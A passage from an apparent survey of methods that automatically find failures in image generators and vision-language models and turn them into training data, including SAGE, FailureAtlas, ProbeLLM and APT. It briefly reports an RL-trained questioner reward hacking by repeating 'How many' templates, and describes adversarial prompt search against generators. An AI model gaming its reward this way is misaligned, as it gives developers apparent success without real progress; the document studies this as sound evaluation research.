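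The algorithm depends on a separate score to identify the failures. In preliminary tests, language models tended to invent problems in correct outputs, and GPT-4o tended to list exactly three problems per output when allowed to list more than one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini similarly raised false alarms when asked to list defects in images, so an image version of the algorithm would also need a reliable pass-or-fail judgement of each image first.

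Chirkova and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately. To test the descriptions, they wrote down the main problem in each of 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets (their table lists 11). Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the automatic descriptions stated the same problem. GPT-4o matched the human description in 66% of cases and the open model Qwen-2.5-32B in 69%. In some of the mismatches, both descriptions were correct. For an answer that was cut off, a person had written that the system reached its length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that the overview was incomplete.

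The two-thirds figure is about single errors and not about the categories. To compare the categories, the researchers grouped the errors in each dataset by hand and measured how closely the automatic grouping agreed. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which takes every pair of errors and checks whether both groupings put the two together or both keep them apart. If $RI$ is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, then

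$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{RI-E[RI]}{\max RI-E[RI]},$$

where $E[RI]$ is the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. Suppose a person groups four errors as {A, B} and {C, D}, and the language model groups them as {A, B, C} and {D}. The two agree on three of the six pairs: A and B are together in both groupings, and D is apart from A and from B in both. But random groupings of these sizes would also agree on half of the pairs on average, so the ARI is 0.

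With GPT-4o, the ARI was 0.14 on the real errors, which is only a little better than chance. A language model also compared the description of each human category with that of its closest automatic one, and judged that about a third of the pairs meant the same. Both scores were much higher, at 0.73 and 0.70, on artificial data that GPT-4o had produced by repeatedly rewording a fixed list of problems. So the algorithm can sort statements that clearly describe the same few problems, but real errors are harder to sort. Part of the difficulty comes from the first step, since an error with the wrong description will often end up in the wrong group.

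The reports for one task, which was to rewrite offensive sentences politely, partly in Russian, illustrate this low agreement. GPT-4o and the human annotator each counted six answers in the wrong language and five that changed the meaning. But GPT-4o counted 12 sentences that were still offensive and 2 refusals, while the annotator counted 7 and 6. A developer could use GPT-4o's report to decide what to look at, but not to decide which problem was more common.

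A simpler alternative is to ask the language model to sort all the descriptions at once. This worked about as well or slightly better on the small real datasets, but failed on larger ones. On artificial data, GPT-4o's ARI fell from 1 with 100 errors to 0.05 with 1,000. The one-at-a-time algorithm did much better on large datasets, but it has no step for merging or splitting types, so the order of the errors can change the report.

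### Searching for the smallest prompt that fails

Grouping can only organise failures that have already been collected, and ordinary prompts may never include the things that a generator can't draw. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, an early attempt to search automatically for prompts that expose failures. SAGE starts from "A photo of a cat", has a language model suggest next words, and uses the generator's gradients (which show how small changes to the input would change the output) to choose words that make the cat disappear. Several image classifiers together check whether there is still a cat. With "A photo of a cat tracking bears", 96% of the images had no cat. People who inspected the failures attributed over 80% of them to the generator and the rest to the classifiers.

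Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, replaced this hunt for individual prompts with a systematic search. They first compiled a vocabulary of 758 objects and other entities, such as "cake" and "camera", and 437 attributes, such as "oval" and "grey". A language model marked which combinations make sense. The search then treats each entity as the root of a tree: "cake" is in the first layer, "oval cake" in the second, and a cake with two attributes in the third. For every layer, the algorithm does the following:

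1. It turns each combination into a simple prompt, and the generator makes 25 images from it.
2. For each image, a VLM (Qwen2-VL-72B) answers one multiple-choice question about the entity and one about each attribute. The options include up to five alternatives from the same category, as well as "Others" and "Can not answer".
3. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the algorithm records the combination as an error slice.
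4. It skips every longer combination that contains a failed one, and moves on to the next layer with the rest.

Suppose all 25 images for "oval cake" show a cake, but only 10 of the cakes are oval. Then 35 of the 50 answers are right, or 70%, and "oval cake" becomes a slice. The search never tries an oval cake with a further attribute. This pruning saves a lot of work and makes each slice the smallest combination that fails. It assumes that adding attributes makes a prompt harder, which is usually but not always true. Chen and colleagues mention that a generator may do better on "a red strawberry" than on "a strawberry".

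To find failures sooner, the algorithm also trains a small neural network on the results so far to predict each combination's success rate. It then tests the combinations with the lowest predicted rates first. In the third layer of the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it found 10,000 slices after testing about 12,500 combinations. At that layer's average failure rate, it would have needed to test about 23,000.

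The full search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, tested 439,467 of roughly 7.4 million possible combinations and needed about 11 million images. It found 247,430 error slices.

| | Combinations tested | Error slices | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 758 | 162 | 21% |
| Entity with one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 84% |
| Entity with two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 44% |

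The researchers compared the VLM's answers with human judgements on five images for each entity and each attribute, but they did not check these slices individually. The VLM and the humans agreed on 96% of the entities and on 84% or 86% of the attributes (the paper gives both figures). Even if every disagreement were a correct image that the VLM rejected, a flawless generator would still score about 90% on prompts with one attribute, above the 80% limit. But that margin is small, and some slices may reflect the VLM's mistakes on attributes that it judges less accurately than average.

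The smaller case studies on newer generators show more clearly what FailureAtlas can add to a hand-written taxonomy. FLUX.1-dev often failed to draw a grey camera but consistently drew cameras in other colours. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, but it could draw a purple one. FineGRAIN's category for putting colours on the right objects, which FLUX.1-dev nearly always passed, would not have revealed a problem specific to grey cameras. However, FailureAtlas can't find failures outside its vocabulary, and it tests only one kind of object at a time, so it would miss every failure that involves two objects, such as cups on the wrong side of a plate.

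Chen and colleagues also examined whether scarce training data could explain the failures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images, so they counted how often each entity and attribute occurred in a sample of one million entries. Those that the generator drew badly were rarer on average. A substantial share of the failed entities also had frequencies below some fraction of the average. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few very common words usually pull the average up and leave most words below it. Some fairly common concepts, such as "badminton" and "sensor", failed as well. Scarce data is a plausible cause of many slices, but the researchers didn't test this directly by adding data and retraining the generator.

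### Dividing a budget between new and known weaknesses

FailureAtlas can enumerate its search space because its prompts have only three parts. Open-ended questions have no such structure, so anyone testing a model on them has to choose between exploring new topics and probing a weakness already found. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. It tests language models on questions with checkable answers, which it organises into two trees. Each new question in the "Macro" tree should cover a new topic, while each new question in the "Micro" tree should be a close variation of an earlier one.

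Each question $v$ in a tree has a visit count $N(v)$, which is the number of follow-up questions generated from it or its descendants, and a count $E(v)$ of how many of those the tested model got wrong. When the algorithm moves down from a question $u$, it picks the follow-up $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is large for questions that the algorithm has rarely used, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers and $\beta=1$, that $u$ has 20 visits. One follow-up has 10 visits and 6 failures, and another has 2 visits and 1 failure. Their values are $0.6+0.55=1.15$ and $0.5+1.22=1.72$, so the algorithm picks the second, although its failure rate is lower. After more visits the second term shrinks, and the algorithm returns to whichever question leads to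 more failures.

A complete step of the search works like this:

1. The algorithm chooses the Macro or the Micro tree and moves down it by the rule above until it reaches a question that can take another follow-up.
2. A language model writes the follow-up. In the Macro tree, it receives a representative sample of earlier questions and has to find a different topic. In the Micro tree, it changes details of the chosen question, such as names or attributes. It can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer.
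3. The tested model answers, and a language model compares the reply with the correct answer.
4. The algorithm adds 1 to $N$ for every question on the path, and also to $E$ if the reply was wrong.

The share of the step budget that went to new topics varied a lot. It was 82% for the language model Ministral-14B on sentence-completion questions, but only 27% for another model, Devstral, on programming tasks.

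ProbeLLM then groups the failures into named modes. A language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and an embedding model converts the question and this description together into a vector. Without the description, the questions would mostly group by topic, and two different mistakes in chemistry would count as one weakness. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of vectors and leaves out isolated failures. A language model then names each group from a few typical failures at its centre and a few at its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right, to keep the name from being too broad. For example, "fails at unit conversion" would be wrong if the tested model fails at converting between two units but succeeds with a third.

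ProbeLLM produced more groups of failures than the standard benchmarks did. For Llama-3.1-8B, clustering the failures on existing benchmarks gave 4 groups averaging 60 failures each, while ProbeLLM gave 19 averaging 13. Both come to about 240 failures, so the larger number of groups could just mean that the failures were divided more finely. Huang and colleagues therefore mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them together. Few of the resulting groups contained failures from both, which suggests that ProbeLLM had found different weaknesses. But the vectors used for clustering also encode the text of the questions, so questions written by a language model could be grouped separately from benchmark questions partly because of their style.

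HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of failures out of its clusters, depending on the tested model, so these failures were never named. Some may be one-off mistakes, and others may belong to failure modes that the search hadn't explored enough for their examples to form a dense group.

### Training a model to ask the questions

The language model that writes ProbeLLM's questions doesn't itself improve during the search. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train the questioner instead. Its target is a VLM, the kind of model that serves as an analyser elsewhere. Three models take part in each training step:

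1. The questioner, itself a VLM, receives a photograph and writes two questions about it.
2. The target VLM, which doesn't change during training, answers them.
3. A larger VLM, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. A valid question is grammatical, asks one thing, needs the image and has one clear answer.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the questioner, with a reward for each question.

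The reward for a question $Q$ is

$$R_Q=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V_Q\,(1-C_Q)-\lambda_2\,(1-V_Q).$$

$V_Q$ is 1 for a valid question and $C_Q$ is 1 for a correct answer, and both are otherwise 0. The questioner therefore gains only from valid questions that the target answers wrongly, and loses $\lambda_2$ for each invalid one. The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. $\delta_{\text{meaning}}$ is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest question that the target has already answered wrongly about the same photograph. $\delta_{\text{wording}}$ is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words. If eight stored questions begin with "How many", a ninth with a similarity of 0.7 would earn $0.3+1/9\approx 0.41$ times $\lambda_1$. A question with a similarity of 0.2 and a new opening would earn $0.8+1=1.8$ times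 $\lambda_1$.

These terms turned out to be essential. The table gives results for a small target, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 1,000 photographs.

| Variety rewarded | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 105 |
| Meaning | 57% | 118 |
| Meaning and wording | 48% | 131 |

Without the two variety terms, the questioner learned to repeat a few question templates, such as "How many", that the target often answered incorrectly. This is reward hacking, because it produces many failures without finding new kinds. With both terms, the failure rate was lower but still above the 40% achieved by the best method without reinforcement learning.

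The questions also became more complicated during training. One asked the target to identify a traffic light directly left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Jain and colleagues take such questions as a sign that the method finds subtler weaknesses. The method may also be finding questions that are simply confusing, even though the verifier was supposed to reject compound ones. The final failure rates come from a different VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with people 75% of the time on whether the target had failed.

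After training, the researchers sorted the questions by the skills needed to answer them. A VLM listed the skills for each question, a clustering program grouped similar skills, and a language model renamed, merged or split the groups. The paper contains two sets of totals. In one, the trained questioner covered 131 skills and the best method without reinforcement learning covered 94. Only the trained questioner covered 36 of the skills, including threat assessment and path tracking. In the other set, the trained questioner covered 126 skills, 11 of which only it covered, and the best method without reinforcement learning covered 109.

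The paper refers to the 126 and 109 as failures and to the 36 as "novel failure modes", but all three are counts of skills. A skill is on the list if more than 20 valid questions require it, even if the target nearly always answers them correctly. For example, "negation processing" is on the list, although one of the larger targets failed fewer than 8% of the questions that required it. A typical question also requires about three skills, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them the target lacks.

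### Why the totals can't be compared

The methods report totals that range from fewer than ten to more than 400,000, but they count different things.

| | What it counts | When a new one is added |
|---|---|---|
| MultiMon | named patterns | a language model recognises a pattern in confused sentences |
| LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge | issue types | an error fits no existing type |
| FailureAtlas | slices | an entity with up to two attributes scores below 80% |
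| ProbeLLM | named clusters | enough similar failures lie close together |
| The trained questioner | skills | more than 20 valid questions require the skill |

Suppose a generator ignores every request for a shape, so that cakes are always round and cameras always rectangular. With 10 shape words and 300 objects, FailureAtlas could record up to 3,000 slices. MultiMon might name one pattern, "ignores shapes", if the text encoder caused the failure. ProbeLLM's clustering might form one group for all shapes or separate groups for food and equipment. A list of skills would include shape recognition and every other skill the same questions required. These totals would all be correct, but they wouldn't show whether the failures had one underlying cause.

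Even within one method, the totals depend on the settings. For the same target, the questioner covered 71 skills when it wrote one question per photograph during training, 131 when it wrote two, and 153 when it wrote four. FailureAtlas found 439,942 slices in SDXL Turbo, far more than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, although SDXL Turbo is the better generator. SDXL Turbo failed less often on simple prompts, so the search pruned fewer combinations and tested more than twice as many as it did for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

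Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the totals of different generators. The test was identical for both generators only in the first layer, which consisted of 758 entities without attributes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 21% of these and SDXL Turbo on 12%.

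## How does a diagnosis become test cases and training data?

After diagnosing a generator's weaknesses, a developer who wants to correct them still has to decide which prompts to train the generator on and how to reward the resulting images. Developers have mostly made these choices by hand, but several research groups now let language models make some or all of them.

### How developers adjust training by hand

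When the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained its image generator Qwen-Image, annotators chose clear, detailed and realistic training pictures to correct "specific shortcomings of the model" (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). For the next version, the team turned known weaknesses into separate rewards. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three VLMs that score images from 1 to 5. One scores how well the image follows the prompt, one how good it looks, and one the quality of portraits. The team added the portrait score because a general score for looks wasn't enough for pictures of people. It penalises wrong numbers of fingers, distorted faces and unnatural body proportions.

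During training, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and the algorithm compares them with each other. The result for image $i$ is its advantage,

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $R_k$ is the score from VLM $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score within the group, and $w_k$ is the weight of the score. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely.

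*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving image qualities different weights for different categories of prompt, such as portraits, landscapes and typography. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image spells a sign correctly but looks dull, scoring one standard deviation above average for following the prompt and one below for looks. If those qualities have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the image's advantage is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, and training favours it. With the weights reversed, the advantage is $-0.4$, and training discourages it. The team also changed the weights during training so that no single quality would dominate.

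Zhang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' report as an example of manual practice, but the Qwen team automated an important step, filtering prompts before training. The generator made several images for each candidate prompt, and a program kept the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward was large enough. When all the images for a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

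People who compared anonymous pairs of images preferred the trained generator. Its Elo rating from these comparisons rose from 1115 to 1193, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the earlier version. The gain comes from the whole training procedure, so it doesn't show how much the choice of weights contributed.

### How APT chooses its own training prompts

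Zhang and colleagues' system, APT (Agentic Post-Training), uses language models to choose training prompts. It first builds an evaluation set of 2,609 prompts with rubrics, which stays the same throughout training. To build this set, a language model lists subjects in ten broad categories, such as people, food and text. GPT-4.1 combines each subject with one to four requirements, such as a count, a position or visible lettering, and writes prompts of 30 to 60 words. GPT-4.1-mini then writes a rubric of up to ten criteria for each prompt.

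The instructions for writing rubrics list five kinds of criteria: lettering, counts, attributes, actions and positions. They don't include visual defects, so a six-fingered hand usually won't lower the generator's score.

Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. APT draws 120 prompts at random from the evaluation set, and the generator makes one image for each.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the VLM, scores every criterion 1 or 0. The prompts, criteria and scores together form a text report.
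3. GPT-5.4 reads the report, looks for recurring weaknesses and writes 480 new prompts. Its instructions ask for "a clear majority" on weak skills, a smaller share on moderately good ones and a few on strong ones.
4. GPT-4.1-mini writes a rubric for each new prompt.
5. The generator trains on the new prompts for 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward for each image is the mean of its criterion scores.

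The next round begins with a new diagnosis of the changed generator. Most generators trained for 400 steps, which makes 20 rounds and 9,600 prompts, while FLUX.1-dev trained for 200 steps. In symbols, round $t$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_t=\mathrm{Diag}(M_t,\mathcal{B}_t),\qquad D_t=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{R}_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=\mathcal{U}(M_t,D_t;V).$$

The diagnosis $\mathrm{Diag}$ tests the generator $M_t$ on the sample $\mathcal{B}_t$ and produces the report $\mathcal{R}_t$. GPT-5.4 and the rubric writer, together written as $\mathcal{G}$, turn the report into the training set $D_t$. The training algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ then updates the generator, with rewards from the VLM $V$. Within a round, it tries to raise the expected reward

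$$J(M_t)=\mathbb{E}_{(p,R)\sim D_t,\;x\sim M_t(\cdot\mid p)}\big[r(x,p)\big],$$

which is the average reward $r$ over the round's prompts $p$ and the images $x$ that the generator makes from them. Because $D_t$ changes every round and concentrates on current weaknesses, $J$ can fall from one round to the next even when the generator has improved.

GPT-5.4 has to find the weaknesses from the report, without seeing any images. The report shows which criteria an image failed, but not how it failed them. If a generator drew every clock at ten past ten, GPT-5.4 might detect that criteria about clocks kept failing, but it couldn't determine what time the clocks showed. Training may not need this detail, since it requires only prompts that exercise the weak skill and a reward that detects success, but a developer who wants to understand the generator does. GPT-5.4's instructions also forbid any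 output except the prompts, so APT doesn't produce a written list of weaknesses.

The same VLM, GPT-4.1-mini, supplies both the diagnosis and the reward, so any kind of error it can't detect will be missing from the report and go unpenalised in training. It also receives the full prompt with every criterion, although Hayes and colleagues found that, for certain failure modes, this made VLMs more likely to confirm that an image was correct.

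### One round with invented scores

Suppose the 120 images produce the following results:

| Kind of criterion | In the report | Met | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Position | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Count | 30 | 12 | 40% |

GPT-5.4 might then write 300 prompts that involve counting, 120 that involve position and 60 that mainly involve colour. One of the counting prompts is "four red cups to the left of a blue plate". Its rubric has the same five criteria as the earlier cups prompt, with four cups instead of three. The generator makes four images:

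| Image | Errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| B | three cups | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | five cups | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | five cups, on the right | 0.6 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.14, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes images like A more likely and images like D less likely, while B and C have no net effect. The generator learns a little about both counting and position.

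If image A had also shown the wrong number of cups, the rewards would have been 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The three images scoring 0.8 would then have had positive advantages despite their wrong counts, because their cups were on the correct side. The generator would have learned about position from a prompt intended to teach counting.

After 20 steps, APT draws another 120 prompts. Suppose 15 of 30 counting criteria now pass, up from 12. The pass rate has risen from 40% to 50%, but with so few criteria and a different set of prompts, that change could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore shift its prompts in response to noise.

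### How much of the gain comes from the diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues tested APT on four generators and averaged the results of five automatic benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmarks test skills such as counting, positioning, following long prompts and rendering text, and none of their prompts were used in training. For comparison, they also trained each generator on prompts that human experts had written for Lens, one of the four. This set had the same number of prompts as APT's, and the rubrics and rewards worked the same way.

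| Generator | Before training | Handcrafted prompts | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 57.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 48.3 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 47.1 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| LongCat-Image | 55.9 | 64.0 | 67.7 |

On average, training on the handcrafted prompts added 8.1 points, and APT added another 3.4. Reinforcement learning with a rubric reward therefore produced about 70% of the improvement without any automatic diagnosis.

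The remaining 3.4 points aren't all due to the diagnosis either. GPT-5.4's prompts may differ from the experts' in length, style or variety, and any of these could affect training. Separating the effects would require a run in which GPT-5.4 writes the same number of prompts without a report, but Zhang and colleagues don't include one.

The handcrafted set was also not tailored to three of the four generators. An expert who had first studied FLUX.1-dev's mistakes might have written better prompts for it. APT's lead was largest on FLUX.1-dev, at 5.5 points, but 4.1 of those points came from one text-rendering benchmark, where 51% of words were correct with APT and 31% with the handcrafted prompts. On Lens, whose developers supplied the handcrafted set, APT's lead was 2.7 points.

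Other experiments changed one part of APT at a time, with Lens as the generator.

| Version of APT | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 71.3 |
| No new diagnosis after each round | 70.3 |
| Prompts for weak skills only | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 looks for fewer kinds of weakness | 69.1 |
| Diagnosis on the OneIG-EN benchmark | 70.9 |
| Diagnosis on the GenEval benchmark | 66.5 |

In the version with fewer kinds of weakness, GPT-5.4's instructions mentioned only object types and visual styles, leaving out attributes, relations and lettering. Lens's GenEval score then fell most on position, from 84% to 67%.

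Zhang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much the averages would vary by chance. Another of their experiments suggests that small differences aren't reliable. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with other language models, the average for Lens ranged from 68.8 with Grok 4.6, where APT barely beat the handcrafted prompts, to 72.3 with Qwen3.5-122B. More capable models didn't consistently do better. The small Qwen3.5-9B reached 70.6, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol reached 70.8. Either the choice of language model matters more than repeating the diagnosis, or results vary by a point or more from run to run. Either way, the 0.9-point gain is weak evidence that repeating the diagnosis helps.

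The consistency across generators is better evidence, since APT had a higher average than the handcrafted set on all four. APT also did slightly better on an autoregressive generator, Janus-Pro, whose GenEval score rose from 78.1 before training to 80.6 with the handcrafted prompts and 81.5 with APT. GenEval checks images with object detectors and classifiers instead of GPT-4.1-mini, so these gains can't come only from overfitting to the VLM that gave the rewards.

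Diagnosing the generator on GenEval made a much larger difference than any other change. GenEval has short, formulaic prompts for six tasks, and a diagnosis based on them led to a lower average on Lens than one based on the handcrafted prompts. The choice of evaluation set also redirected the training, as the table shows for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The figures are the percentage of images that passed each of three GenEval tasks.

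| | Before training | APT's own evaluation set | GenEval as evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26 | 34 | 68 |
| Two objects | 85 | 93 | 75 |
| Colours on the right objects | 56 | 66 | 36 |

With the GenEval diagnosis, the generator became far better at placing objects but worse at drawing two objects together and at giving each the right colour. It also fell below its starting score on DPG, a benchmark of long prompts. The standard version of APT avoided these losses, but the generator still placed objects poorly, scoring slightly lower than after training on the handcrafted prompts (37%). Most of the average gain didn't depend on the diagnosis, but the diagnosis strongly influenced which skills improved.

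Training also made the images less varied. Lens's diversity score on OneIG-EN fell from 0.257 to 0.184 with the handcrafted prompts and to 0.174 with APT. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a known effect of reinforcement learning. APT's diagnosis couldn't have detected the loss of variety, because each rubric applies to one image at a time.

### Whether each generator needs its own data

If the diagnosis identifies weaknesses specific to one generator, the resulting prompts should help that generator more than others. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each generator for 200 steps on the prompts APT had written for each of the four generators. The table gives the GenEval scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

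| Generator | Before training | Lens's prompts | Stable Diffusion 3.5's | FLUX.1's | LongCat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 70.2 | 85.1 | 83.3 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 68.4 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66.0 | 67.9 | 72.6 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| LongCat-Image | 72.7 | 82.3 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 82.8 |

Every generator did best with the prompts tailored to it, both here and on the average of three benchmarks, but the advantage was often tiny. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and LongCat-Image scored only 0.1 points lower with FLUX.1-dev's prompts than with their own. FLUX.1-dev benefited most from tailoring, scoring at least 2.2 points higher with its own prompts than with any other set.

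APT seems to have misjudged LongCat-Image's counting, which was one of its weaker skills. LongCat-Image passed 58% of the counting tests before training, 69% after training on the prompts written for it, and 76% after training on those written for FLUX.1-dev. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pass rate fell from 59% to 55% after training on LongCat-Image's prompts, but rose to 78% after training on its own. GPT-5.4 probably wrote too few counting prompts for LongCat-Image, or unsuitable ones.

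### Prompts that succeed half the time

APT looks for prompts that expose a weakness, but the hardest prompts aren't always the most useful for training. If a generator never draws the right number of objects, it has no correct image to learn from. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses prompts on which its generator sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

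The benefit is easiest to see when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the generator succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the generator always succeeds or always fails. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight images would contain no successes ($0.95^8\approx0.66$). At 50%, more than 99% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

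The generator in this study was BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes a line of reasoning before it draws. It uses the same visual encoder to interpret images and to help generate them, so the researchers suspected that it would struggle to draw what VLMs struggle to see. They built the training set as follows:

1. They started from nine visual patterns that VLMs were known to misread, and tested prompts by hand until they had some that failed about half the time.
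2. They sorted these into five categories: relative position, orientation, text, number of objects, and structural characteristics.
3. They gave about 50 examples per category to the language model Llama 3 70B, which expanded them to about 3,500 prompts.
4. BAGEL produced 100 samples for each prompt, each with a line of reasoning and an image, for a total of 357,300.
5. A VLM scored each image by the probability it gave to the answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt.

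The researchers compared six possible rewards, including CLIP similarity and two preference scores. Only the VLM's "yes" probability clearly separated good images from bad ones, with most values near 0 or 1. The other five gave successes and failures similar scores, which would have wasted the variation the prompts were chosen to produce.

BAGEL then trained on its own samples, with each sample weighted by

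$$w=\exp(\beta r),\qquad \beta=5,$$

where $r$ is the normalised reward. A sample whose reward is higher by 1 therefore counts $e^5\approx148$ times as much. This raised the GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.83. Training on the same samples without the weights gave only 0.79, so most of the gain depended on knowing which samples were good. The largest improvements were in position (from 0.50 to 0.61) and in giving objects the right colours (from 0.62 to 0.72).

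Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues report that these prompts also worked better than broad collections of image captions and prompts modelled on benchmarks. This supports targeted training data, but people had done most of the diagnosis. The gains were uneven. On DPG's long prompts, the score rose only from 84.0 to 84.4. This was still below the 85.1 that BAGEL had scored before training when it generated images without writing any reasoning.

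The researchers suggest automating the search by generating many prompts and keeping those whose rewards vary most. The Qwen team's filter does this. It could also help APT, because GPT-5.4 receives only one image's results per prompt and can't distinguish a skill the generator never gets right from one it gets right half the time.

### Deliberately creating failures

Another way to get training pairs is to make the bad examples on purpose. In preference training, a generator learns from pairs of images in which one is better than the other. People or reward models usually decide which is better, but no judgement is needed if a program creates the worse image by adding a known error.

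*What to Show and How to Show* applies this idea in a method called F-GPS (Failure-Guided Preference Supervision). The method identifies recurring failure modes, breaks them into small components, and turns these into programs that add controlled errors while preserving the rest of the content. For a shop sign that should read "OPEN", a program might repeat or distort a letter and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Because the two versions differ only in the lettering, the generator can learn from that difference alone.

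The paper tests the method on text rendering and reports that generators followed their prompts better. *Di3PO* (2026) also builds pairs of images for text rendering, where either software can check the lettering or the way the pair is built guarantees which image is correct. It reports that Stable Diffusion XL rendered text more accurately after training on such pairs.

Text suits this approach because a program can easily misspell a word. Realistic errors in hands or in how objects support each other would be harder to program. The artificial errors also have to resemble the generator's own. A generator that usually merges letters may learn little from signs with cleanly drawn but wrong letters. The diagnosis therefore has to describe what the errors look like, which APT's list of passes and failures doesn't do.

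### A stronger model that explains the errors

In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to examine the errors themselves. The model they improve is LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker VLM, so the results are only indirect evidence about image generators.

The method starts with questions from the training sets of four benchmarks that LLaVA answers wrongly and GPT-4o answers correctly. GPT-4o receives the image, the question, the correct answer and LLaVA's answer, and explains what probably went wrong. When LLaVA described a pink, green and white sweater as just "pink", GPT-4o suggested that LLaVA had focused on the dominant colour and missed details of the pattern. GPT-4o then wrote new questions that required the same skill, such as one about the patterns and textures of outfits on a runway.

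Some of the new questions use the original images. For others, GPT-4o also describes a new image, and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell produces it. GPT-4o then rates each example from 1 to 3, and only those rated 3 stay in the dataset. This filter removed 81% of the examples with generated images for VizWiz, a benchmark of photographs taken by visually impaired people, but only 5% for InfoVQA, which uses real infographics. The final dataset has 553,992 examples.

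Five annotators gave 209 of the explanations an average rating of 2.81 out of 3, so GPT-4o's account of the error usually seemed right to them. To test the training data, the researchers added either real questions or the same number of synthetic ones to LLaVA's usual training set.

| Benchmark | No extra data | Real questions | Same number of synthetic questions | Largest synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
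| InfoVQA | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.3 |
| ScienceQA | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| OK-VQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 61.5 |

The synthetic questions did better than real ones on two of the three benchmarks, and on all three they did better than several existing synthetic datasets that didn't target LLaVA's errors. But Ben Melech Stan and colleagues derived their questions from the training sets of these same benchmarks, which gave them an advantage in subject matter and style. On five other benchmarks, a mixed set of about 125,000 synthetic examples improved LLaVA's scores by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. The comparisons therefore don't show how much of the larger gains on the first three benchmarks came from explaining the errors.

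The data also helped models whose errors GPT-4o had never examined. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the examples written for LLaVA raised its score from 42.4 to 53.0 on OK-VQA and from 67.9 to 85.5 on ScienceQA, but didn't change its score on InfoVQA. As with APT's prompts, much of the benefit wasn't specific to the diagnosed model.

It is unclear how strong the analyser has to be. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also had a much smaller VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, write the examples. In their 2025 preprint, its examples produced worse results than GPT-4o's on both InfoVQA and OK-VQA. In the version published at AAAI in 2026, GPT-4o's examples still produced a larger gain on OK-VQA (10% compared with 3.5%), but Qwen2-VL-7B's produced a larger one on InfoVQA (7% compared with 2.7%).

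The method is more clearly limited by using only questions that the analyser can answer itself, which discards every weakness that LLaVA shares with GPT-4o. APT's analyser must correctly count the cups in another model's picture, but it doesn't need to be able to draw four cups itself.

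## How often is the analyser wrong?

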